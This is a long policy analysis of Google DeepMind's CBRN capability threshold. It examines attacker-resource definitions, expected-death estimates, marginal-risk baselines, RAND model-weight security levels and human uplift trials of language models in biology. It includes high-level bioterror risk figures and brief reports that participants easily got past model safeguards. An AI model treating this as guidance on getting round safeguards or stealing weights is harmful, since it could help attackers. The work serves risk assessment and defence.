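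With these figures, the outcome could depend on the word "medium" in Google's definition. The total would be 90 expected deaths if the rule covered only low-resourced actors and 2,090 if it covered both groups.

The formula assumes the model changes only the chance of success. A model that makes an attack look feasible may also lead more people to try one. If low-resourced attempts rose from 100 to 300 a year, expected deaths from those attempts would rise from 10 without the model to 300 with it. That is an increase of 290, compared with 90 if attempts stayed at 100.

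### GovAI's estimate for bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a fuller calculation of this kind for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. The aim was to convert the results of capability tests into estimates of risk. The calculation covers individuals and groups of up to five who engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies six quantities:

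1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then estimated how the answer would change if AI passed two tests. One is a randomized trial in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a known virus within three months by 10 percentage points. The other is a planning exercise in which expert judges rate the graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. A further scenario adds AI that helps find new viruses with pandemic potential. The table gives the central estimates, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses, before any safeguards.

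| | Baseline | AI passes the laboratory and planning tests | AI also helps find new viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.63%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

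When AI passes the first two tests, the number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have no doctorate, and Righetti assumes they are much less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. Those biologists also contribute heavily to the baseline. Graduates with the necessary money outnumber them by more than 100 to 1, but the biologists are about 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory.

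The factors also reinforce one another. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only the share who would try rises to one in a million. If both happen, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Righetti also estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles, so a model that helps only people willing to work for a year adds less risk than one that brings results in three to six months.

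Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, reviewed the figures. Their median estimates were 2,000 expected deaths a year in the baseline and 8,000 once AI passes the first two tests. The reviewers' agreement with Righetti's estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had read a draft containing those estimates. The experts' medians alone rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, and some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

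The evidence is weakest on how many people would try and on whether a known virus would spread. The average death toll also depends heavily on the weight given to very rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. The calculation therefore supports the claim that such AI could multiply the risk several times over better than it supports any particular number of deaths. It also omits chemical weapons and groups of more than five people, some of which Google's term "medium resourced" may cover, so the total risk from such AI could be higher.

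### "Severe" and "significant" harm

The 12,000 expected deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's first scenario would count as severe harm under OpenAI's policy, which defines it as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google's framework doesn't allow the same comparison because it gives no figure for "severe" harm at the CCL or "significant" harm at the TCL. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* recommends that later editions explain how the two differ in practice.

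Even with a numerical cutoff, "severe" would be ambiguous, because it could describe either the size of one attack or the total harm a model adds in a year. The table shows how these two readings can conflict, using invented cases and an invented cutoff of 1,000 deaths.

| | Many small attacks | A rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Added attacks per year | 50 | 0.0001 (one every 10,000 years) |
| Deaths per attack | 40 | 1,000,000 |
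| Added expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 100 |
| Severe by the size of the attack? | No | Yes |
| Severe by the yearly total? | Yes | No |

The phrase "expected harm" in the CCL's definition supports judging by the yearly total. But Google's definition of the TCL refers to "CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm", which concerns the size of the attack. Judging by size alone would put a model at the CCL for adding even a tiny chance of a catastrophe, while judging by the total alone could leave out the rare disasters that a framework for severe risks exists to prevent.

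The most sensible reading combines them, so a model reaches the CCL if it adds a real chance of an attack large enough to count as severe. The TCL would then require a similar chance of a smaller attack, which fits its reference to "material risk".

Google might reasonably reply that a published figure would suggest more precision than anyone has. If the threshold were 10,000 expected deaths a year, Righetti's range of 1,200 to 305,000 would fall on both sides of it. But a figure would still help outsiders who disagreed with a decision tell whether Google had estimated the risk differently or was willing to tolerate more deaths.

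### A baseline without generative AI

Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, so it does not rise as other companies release better chatbots. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success without generative AI, 5 percent with the models already available, and 5.5 percent with a new Gemini model. The new model adds half a percentage point over existing models, but 4.5 points over Google's baseline.

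In version 2.0, Google used a different kind of baseline for its cyberattack uplift level. It measured the savings against "2024 AI technology and tooling", which already included that year's models.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that if developers compare each model with those already available, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Eight releases that each add half a percentage point would take the attacker in the example from 1 percent to 5 percent, though no single increase would look alarming. Google's baseline guards against this because the eighth model would count as adding all four points.

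Testers approximate a world without generative AI by giving the comparison group only the internet. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's red-teamers compared the model's answers with summaries of what the web alone offered, rather than comparing groups of people. The approximation is getting harder to maintain now that search engines display AI-written answers.

### When other companies' models count

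Google uses the fixed baseline only to decide whether a model has reached a CCL. When it decides whether to release the model, it may also consider competitors' models. In the example, the 4.5 points could put the new Gemini model at the CCL, but the governance body could then take into account that releasing it adds only half a point. Google also lists such comparisons among the possible grounds for a safety case, so competitors' models can strengthen the case, though Google must still make one.

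There is a good argument for counting this "marginal" risk, the risk that one more model adds. If an equally capable model is free to download and refuses nothing, strict safeguards on Gemini stop few attackers but still turn away some biologists with legitimate questions. The Frontier Model Forum says safety frameworks are most valuable for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data.

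That last point comes from Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief that accepts marginal risk in general but doubts that competitors are the right baseline. The brief notes that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. It also sets out three conditions that must hold if matching a competitor's weaker safeguards is to add no risk of misuse:

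- Attackers know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The first two look especially doubtful for attackers with few resources. A novice is more likely to try a famous chatbot than an obscure model, and running a large downloadable model takes hardware and some technical skill. A developer must also judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside. In May 2025, Anthropic could not be sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the company's threshold, so judgments about other companies' models are likely to be less reliable.

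Another worry is that every developer will cite the others' models to justify weaker safeguards. The first company to release a model at a given level can't do this under Google's rule, because the rule's example requires another public model at the same level with less effective safeguards. But once one company has released such a model with weak safeguards, all the rest can cite it, and the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom".

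*marginal risk is bs*, a blog post, adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, the total rises by 10 percent. One reader replied that extra developers can matter less than this suggests, and invented a scenario in which a third developer of superhuman AI raises the chance of human extinction from 86.4 to 89.28 percent. The author accepted the correction. But the example also exposes a flaw in the marginal approach. The third developer adds less than three points only because the danger is already so great, so a rule based only on marginal risk would be most lenient when the total risk was highest.

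Marginal risk is a fair reason to relax a safeguard that has become useless, as it may if an equally capable model is well known, easy to use and impossible to recall. When that model runs on a competitor's servers, marginal risk is a poor reason, because the competitor could tighten its safeguards the next day, and this would achieve little if Google had already loosened its own.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy addresses part of this problem. According to Williams and colleagues, it allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if OpenAI announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Google does not commit in version 3.1 to announcing that a competitor's model influenced a release.

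Google applies similar reasoning to protecting model weights, and its wording on this has become more permissive. In version 2.0, Google said it might adjust its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, the comparison has been with public models "that have weaker security applied". Under the earlier condition, competitors' models served as evidence that a capability was fairly harmless, but the current condition could apply even if those models had already contributed to an attack.

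## Why the attacker's limited means were used to set the security level

Google uses the attacker's limited means to define the CBRN level, and also cites them as a reason why the weights of a model at that level need only moderate protection against theft. Someone who can't afford a laboratory usually can't afford a team of hackers either, but this reasoning assumes that the person who misuses the weights also steals them.

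### RAND's classes of attacker

Google takes its scale of protection from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which examines how to protect a model's weights from different kinds of thieves. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, then sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the attacker's resources and abilities. The table gives RAND's definitions of the lowest three classes, with OC3 split into its two parts.

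| Class | People and skills | Time | Budget | Advantages at the start | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
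| OC3, outside groups | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations |
| OC3, insiders | Much less expertise than the outside groups | Not specified | Much less than the outside groups | Access to the company's sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |

The two highest classes, OC4 and OC5, describe nation-states. OC4 corresponds to about 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, and OC5 to about 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion.

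These figures are rough, but they make the classes usable. A budget of $200,000 is clearly too large for OC2 and within the range of OC3, whereas people could disagree about whether it makes a group "medium resourced". RAND's scale counts money, skill, staff, time, infrastructure and access together, so it resembles the reading of "low-resourced" that covers all of an attacker's means, but with numbers.

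RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification. Insiders fit it poorly because they have little money or hacking expertise but excellent access, much like the suspected anthrax letter-writer in his laboratory. RAND groups them with criminal syndicates only because defending against either takes a similar investment.

Google could define its CBRN attacker the same way, by specifying how many people it has, their training, how much time they have and their budget. It would need its own figures, because RAND's describe hacking operations and $10,000 buys very different things in a laboratory.

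A system at each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) can probably stop attackers of the class with the same number. SL2 mainly means applying good industry practice everywhere. A company at SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off employees' own devices, encrypts them, logs sensitive access, guards its data centers and brings in outside security reviewers.

At SL3, the company must assume an attacker may already be inside. It gives fewer people access to the weights, requires them to use software that hinders copying, runs an insider threat program and maintains two independent layers of security. Google has adopted RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of specific measures.

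### The argument for level 2

Google first recommended SL2 for the CBRN level in version 2.0, and its reasoning has changed little since. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A leak of the weights of a model at the CBRN level could be highly damaging.
2. The attackers whom such a model helps most have low to medium resources.
3. These attackers are unlikely to be capable of stealing the weights.
4. Security at about SL2 is therefore enough.

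The opening premise is well supported. People who obtain the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards, and since version 3.0 Google has also said that defenses against some CBRN threats are hard to build. RAND considered misuse of stolen weights "eminently feasible" and estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Google did not state the second premise in version 2.0, because the level's definition specified low-resourced actors. Google first stated the premise in version 3.0, when it added medium-resourced actors.

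That change made the third premise harder to defend. In version 2.0, Google had said that low-resourced actors were unlikely to pose "a substantial exfiltration threat" (that is, to steal the weights). In version 3.0, it said only that the wider group was unlikely to pose such a threat "at the level of RAND OC3 groups". Even this weaker claim is doubtful for the richest actors who might count as medium-resourced. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organizations in OC3, and Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of times the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation. The claim holds only if "medium" excludes groups like Aum or if such groups can't find capable hackers.

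The premise may also become less true over time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, warns that AI models will increasingly empower "less-resourced adversaries" who threaten AI systems. If AI makes hacking cheaper, people who could not have stolen a model's weights in 2025 may later be able to do so on the same budget. Google says it may adjust its recommendations as its understanding of the risks changes, but its CBRN reasoning doesn't mention that AI could make theft easier.

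### A thief who passes the weights on

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because weights can be copied. A criminal group might steal them to extort money from Google and publish them if the company refused to pay, or an angry employee might post them online. A low-resourced attacker would then only need to download them. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have already leaked irreversibly.

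As an example with invented figures, suppose that low-resourced attackers have a 0.1 percent chance of stealing a model's weights themselves in a given year. Better-resourced thieves and insiders have a 5 percent chance, and one in five of their thefts makes the weights public. Low-resourced attackers then have about a 1.1 percent chance of obtaining the weights, and about 90 percent of that risk comes from other people's thefts. Even if only one theft in 50 made the weights public, other people's thefts would account for half the risk.

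RAND's experts saw a large difference between the thieves SL2 is meant to stop (OC2) and the next class (OC3). They estimated each class's chances of success with various methods against an ordinary technology company with basic security. An OC2 attacker had at most a 20 percent chance of making progress toward the weights through bribery, compared with 60 to 80 percent for an OC3 attacker. For finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw, the chances were 20 to 40 percent for OC2 and 60 to 80 percent for OC3.

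These are rough averages of expert opinion, and Google is presumably harder to steal from than an ordinary company. But RAND also warns that SL2 leaves out insiders, whom it calls "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level".

The attacker's limited means are a poor reason for choosing SL2, although the level might still be justified on other grounds. A single thief willing to share the weights could make them available to others, and a leak can't be undone. Google could reply that many thieves would keep the weights to themselves, since a rival company or a government would lose its advantage by publishing them. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, so a published copy would not help every novice. Both points reduce the danger, but an employee with a grudge might still publish the weights, and criminals could run the model on their own computers and sell access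 to it.

Anthropic's comparable threshold shows how much the argument depends on the choice of attacker. The rich novices in Anthropic's assessment could try to hire a hacker or bribe an employee, so Google's third premise would be much harder to defend for them, even if no other thief ever shared the weights. A policy can avoid this problem by choosing the thief separately from the weapons attacker. RAND, citing Anthropic's policy as an example, noted that such policies often define their levels by the threat actors that security must keep out.

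### Innovation costs and the rest of the field

One possible reason for stopping at SL2 is that tighter security slows research. Google makes this argument for its cyberattack and manipulation levels, where it also expects society to adapt, for instance through automated cyber defense. It makes neither point in its CBRN entry, where it treats the difficulty of building defenses as a reason for more security. In version 3.0, Google still recommended SL2 for all three misuse levels. For CBRN, the only specific reason it gave for not going higher was the attacker's limited means.

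The harm to innovation could still matter, since Google says it balances safety with innovation when it judges any safeguard. RAND's experts disagreed about how large that harm would be. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. But their sharpest disagreements about lost productivity were over measures in SL4 and SL5.

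Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's scale to the techniques behind AI progress, which are harder to contain than weights. They expect security level 3 (SL3) to impose noticeable constraints but think it is probably achievable within a recognizable corporate structure. The burden of security is therefore a stronger objection to the top two levels than to SL3.

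Google also argues that its security recommendations will work only if "the entire frontier AI field applies them". If another developer has an equally capable model and guards it badly, a thief can steal that model instead. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google said that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It dropped this condition in version 3.0.

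This argument is reasonable when several developers have similar models, though each poorly guarded model still adds a chance of a leak. It is weak when one developer is well ahead, because poor security elsewhere doesn't give a thief the leading model. It also applies equally to every level of security, so it can't explain why Google chose SL2 rather than SL3.

Google also allows less security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Openly releasing a model at the CBRN level would give the weights to the same actors whose inability to steal them was the reason for choosing SL2.

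### From no assigned level to "Security Level 2+"

The first edition, version 1.0, contained no such argument because it didn't assign a security level to any critical capability level (CCL). Google listed five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4, and left matching them with the CCLs to future work. Level 0 was standard industry practice. Level 1 limited access to the most valuable models, and Google equated it roughly with level 3 on RAND's scale.

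When Google recommended SL2 in version 2.0, it therefore appeared to choose a level weaker than the lowest special protection on its earlier scale. The comparison is inexact, because version 1.0 used an interim edition of RAND's work. In its post announcing version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said the new recommendations would help identify "where the strongest efforts to curb exfiltration risk are needed". The strongest recommendations, SL3 and SL4, were for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Version 3.0 left the CBRN recommendation at SL2.

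In version 3.1, Google raised it to "Security Level 2+", a category of its own that RAND's scale doesn't include. It consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google's examples include:

- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- checks of training data for signs of tampering
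- exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers
- a search for intruders and a response to incidents around the clock

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the higher standard as especially valuable when concern about insiders at AI companies is growing. Google describes its recommendations as the minimum for the field and says its own security may often exceed them.

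Google kept its old reasoning alongside the new recommendation, and the two don't fit together well. It still says that the actors who gain most from the model are unlikely to threaten the weights as the insiders and well-resourced non-state groups in RAND's OC3 would. But if only thefts by low-resourced actors mattered, the added measures would be unnecessary.

The old reasoning might now explain why Google stops short of recommending SL3, rather than why SL2 is enough. Google may not have reconsidered the CBRN argument, since it raised the recommendation for cyberattacks and manipulation at the same time. Its change log gives only a general reason, protection against non-state actors and insiders. Either way, Google has in practice accepted much of the objection that other people might steal the weights, without saying so or revising the argument.

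Google has not accepted that the answer is full SL3. Some of its examples resemble measures that RAND lists at that level, such as an insider threat program and advanced testing by mock attackers. But most of Google's examples help a company vet its staff and detect attacks, whereas RAND's main defenses against insiders are to let fewer people reach the weights and to make the weights harder to copy. In version 3.1, Google's level 3 includes measures to prevent "unilateral access", in which one employee can reach the weights alone. Google recommends that level for models that substantially accelerate AI development, but not for models at the CBRN threshold.

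## How uplift to such an actor is tested

To decide whether a model has reached the CBRN level, Google has to judge how much further an attacker with low to medium resources would get by using it. Nobody can test this with real weapons, so developers and outside researchers rely on four kinds of substitute tests. The table lists them from least to most realistic.

| Test | What it measures | Attacker's skill | Attacker's resources |
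|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmarks | Whether the model picks the right answers | Not represented | Not represented |
| Open-ended questions graded by specialists | Whether the model's explanations are accurate and complete | At most, described in the question | At most, described in the question |
| Scenario red-teaming against the web | What testers planning an imagined attack get from the model beyond what the web offers | Described in the scenario | Described in the scenario |
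| Controlled trials with people | How much better people do with the model than similar people do without it | Depends on whom the organizers recruit | Depends on what the organizers supply |

### What benchmark scores can rule out

Three multiple-choice benchmarks are common in this field. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and a model gets full credit only if it picks out every true statement in a list. LAB-Bench covers research skills such as interpreting protocols and DNA sequences. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge close to hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. All three measure the model alone, so their scores do not reflect the eventual user's expertise or resources.

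A low score can help rule a danger out, because a model that can't pick the right answer from a list is unlikely to guide a beginner through the same problem. Even with a model that scores well, an attacker still has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers, obtain the means and carry out the work, so a high score can't establish the danger.

A hypothetical example shows why falling short of experts on a benchmark is stronger evidence that a model is safe than beating them is that it is dangerous. Suppose that 10 percent of new models would give attackers serious uplift, and that 95 percent of those models and 60 percent of the harmless ones would beat the experts. Beating the experts would then raise the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10 percent to about 15 percent, while falling short would lower it to about 1.4 percent.

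Low scores are reassuring only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models alone on a set of virology design problems and scored each refusal as zero. This is fair for a product with its safeguards on, but it understates what the model could do for someone who got around them.

Until recently, companies could rule out danger by showing that their models scored below biology experts, according to METR's (2026) account of lessons from a laboratory trial that one of its researchers helped to lead. Developers have largely been unable to do this since early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

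It is unclear what such a score means for a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many of the questions in technical language. Novices may not know enough to ask such questions or spot a bad answer.

### Graded answers and red-teaming

Open-ended questions are closer to real use than multiple-choice ones because the model has to explain something itself. Specialists then grade the explanation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon tested its Nova Premier model this way in 2025, with three specialists and 120 prompts. The grades measure how good the advice is, but not whether it adds anything to what the web offers or whether the reader could act on it.

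In Gupta and colleagues' study, specialists rated an unreleased model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the kind of weapon. Yet the model materially improved people's attack plans for only one of the four kinds of weapon.

A question can mention the attacker's circumstances, but the specialists still grade a text, and nobody with a small budget has to follow it.

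In scenario red-teaming, testers play the attacker in an imagined plot and compare the model's help with what they can find on the web alone. They can ask follow-up questions and pursue whichever step looks promising. Testers who get the model to solve a hard problem have proved that it can, but not how often an ordinary user would get the same help, because specialists know what to ask for and can't easily forget it when they play a novice. Failing to find dangerous help is reassuring only if the testers were skilled and had enough time.

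In a 2024 study that Gupta and colleagues summarize, RAND made this method more like an experiment. It randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

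### The Active Site laboratory trial

Controlled trials test real people in place of a hypothetical attacker. If participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, a difference in the groups' performance that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the model.

Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it, and staff from Google DeepMind and other developers helped with its design and operation. The forum also had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues, who report the results, say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design.

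The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Firewalls blocked the second group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. These models included Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added during the trial.

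The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but Active Site kept them separate and used no dangerous pathogen. Participants received goals rather than instructions and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three "core" tasks (cells, DNA and virus).

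The table gives the main results. A risk ratio is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
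| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial found no benefit on its main outcome, but the estimate is very imprecise. It is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with them raising it more than two and a half times. Active Site planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without the models and 40.4 percent with them. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

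The secondary results give more evidence of uplift. People with access to the models successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed the step. They estimate an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

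Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes finishing all the core tasks as its most demanding measure. Someone who nearly finished counted as a failure, as did someone who never started. Partial progress could matter in practice, since an attacker need not stop after eight weeks. But the researchers chose the estimate for a "typical" task after the trial, and its interval includes no effect. The statistically significant result for growing cells excludes people who missed sessions, so the two groups may no longer be fully comparable.

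Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to do things by hand. Over the trial, participants with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

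Most specialists had expected the models to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results came out. The respondents' median predictions for the main outcome were 12 percent without the models and 27 percent with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again afterward, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

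### Novices at a computer

A study by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers found much larger gains. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems that required only a computer. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically worked on one longer task under one of the two conditions, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

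Language models made the novices about three and a half times as accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success, although the abstract presents it as how many times more accurate the novices became.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent with the internet alone and 28 percent with the models, compared with 22 percent for experts using the internet. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The comparison was not entirely even, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

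The novices still failed to make use of much of the models' ability. On a molecular biology test, novices using the models scored 25 percent, while the models alone scored 49 percent. Safeguards did little to stop participants, since about 90 percent of those with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### Why the two studies point different ways

Both studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025, so better AI does not explain why their results differ. The most obvious difference between the studies is that one measured correct answers and the other measured physical results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. Scale AI also acknowledges that people would still have to put the knowledge in its study into practice.

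The way each study counted success widened the gap. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, but Active Site's main outcome required three successes. If a model raised a novice's chance at each of three independent tasks from 40 to 45 percent, the chance of completing all three would rise only from 6.4 to 9.1 percent, or about two more people in a group the size of Active Site's. Comparing single tasks is fairer. For growing cells, Active Site's results amount to an odds ratio of about 1.8, which is well below 4.16 but, unlike its main outcome, in the same direction.

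The participants differed too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices were new to biology but had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them.

The contrast between digital and physical work only partly explains the results, because the models also failed at a digital part of the laboratory trial. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made poor laboratory technique look like the main obstacle.

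Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models gave no benefit on one digital task, a set of virology design problems. Novices scored 58 percent with the internet alone and 53 percent with the models. The organizers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the models had less to add. Similarly, if organizers supply resources that attackers normally lack, a trial can't show how much a model would help attackers get them.

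### Trials and newer models

The laboratory trial's findings are already dated, since newer models give novices better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 also respond better to poorly written prompts, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only a small change if the trial were repeated. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of people with language models would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

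Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a much worse result would mean. If a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25 percent with the models and 5 percent without them, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double their estimate of the risk, which is one reason a trial result can't be treated as a direct measure of expected harm.

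The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, adds little evidence. Reflection tested whether an early version of its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a virus. It concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but the sample was small, and the results included a large outlier and were not statistically significant.

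A comparison between two models can't support that conclusion by itself, because both might help equally. Google's baseline would also require a comparison with people who had no generative AI. The participants did no laboratory work, but Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Trials will probably continue to lag behind releases. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes large trials about every six months, with developers using the results to check the cheaper benchmarks they can run on every model. It says this makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which is no longer possible once people have downloaded a model's weights.

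### Low skill, but not low resources

Both larger studies chose participants for their lack of knowledge, but neither made them work with an attacker's limited means. Active Site gave its novices a working laboratory, cells, ready-made DNA, a sequencing service and pay for their time, so even a participant with no savings was well resourced during the trial. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. The problems that Zhang and colleagues set needed no laboratory, so a shortage of equipment could not hold anyone back.

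These studies therefore test low skill rather than low resources. If "low-resourced" refers only to material resources, Active Site's participants were not low-resourced. If it covers all means, including skill, they were low-resourced only in skill. The trial is more relevant to Google's current wording, since "medium resourced" actors may include rich novices.

The trial still provides some evidence about poor novices. If a model can't help a novice do the work in a well-equipped laboratory, it probably can't help one do the same work in a worse one. But a poor attacker might benefit from advice on saving money or replacing missing equipment, which Active Site's participants had little need for. A null result therefore doesn't exclude this kind of uplift, which should matter most for a rule about resources.

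A positive result would also be difficult to apply, but for a different reason. If a later trial found that AI tripled novices' success in a laboratory that someone else had paid for, that would be alarming, but it wouldn't show how many low-resourced actors could get access to such a laboratory.

Neither study covers trained scientists with little money. METR wants researchers to begin piloting studies of expert uplift, but warns that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the task is to create something new.

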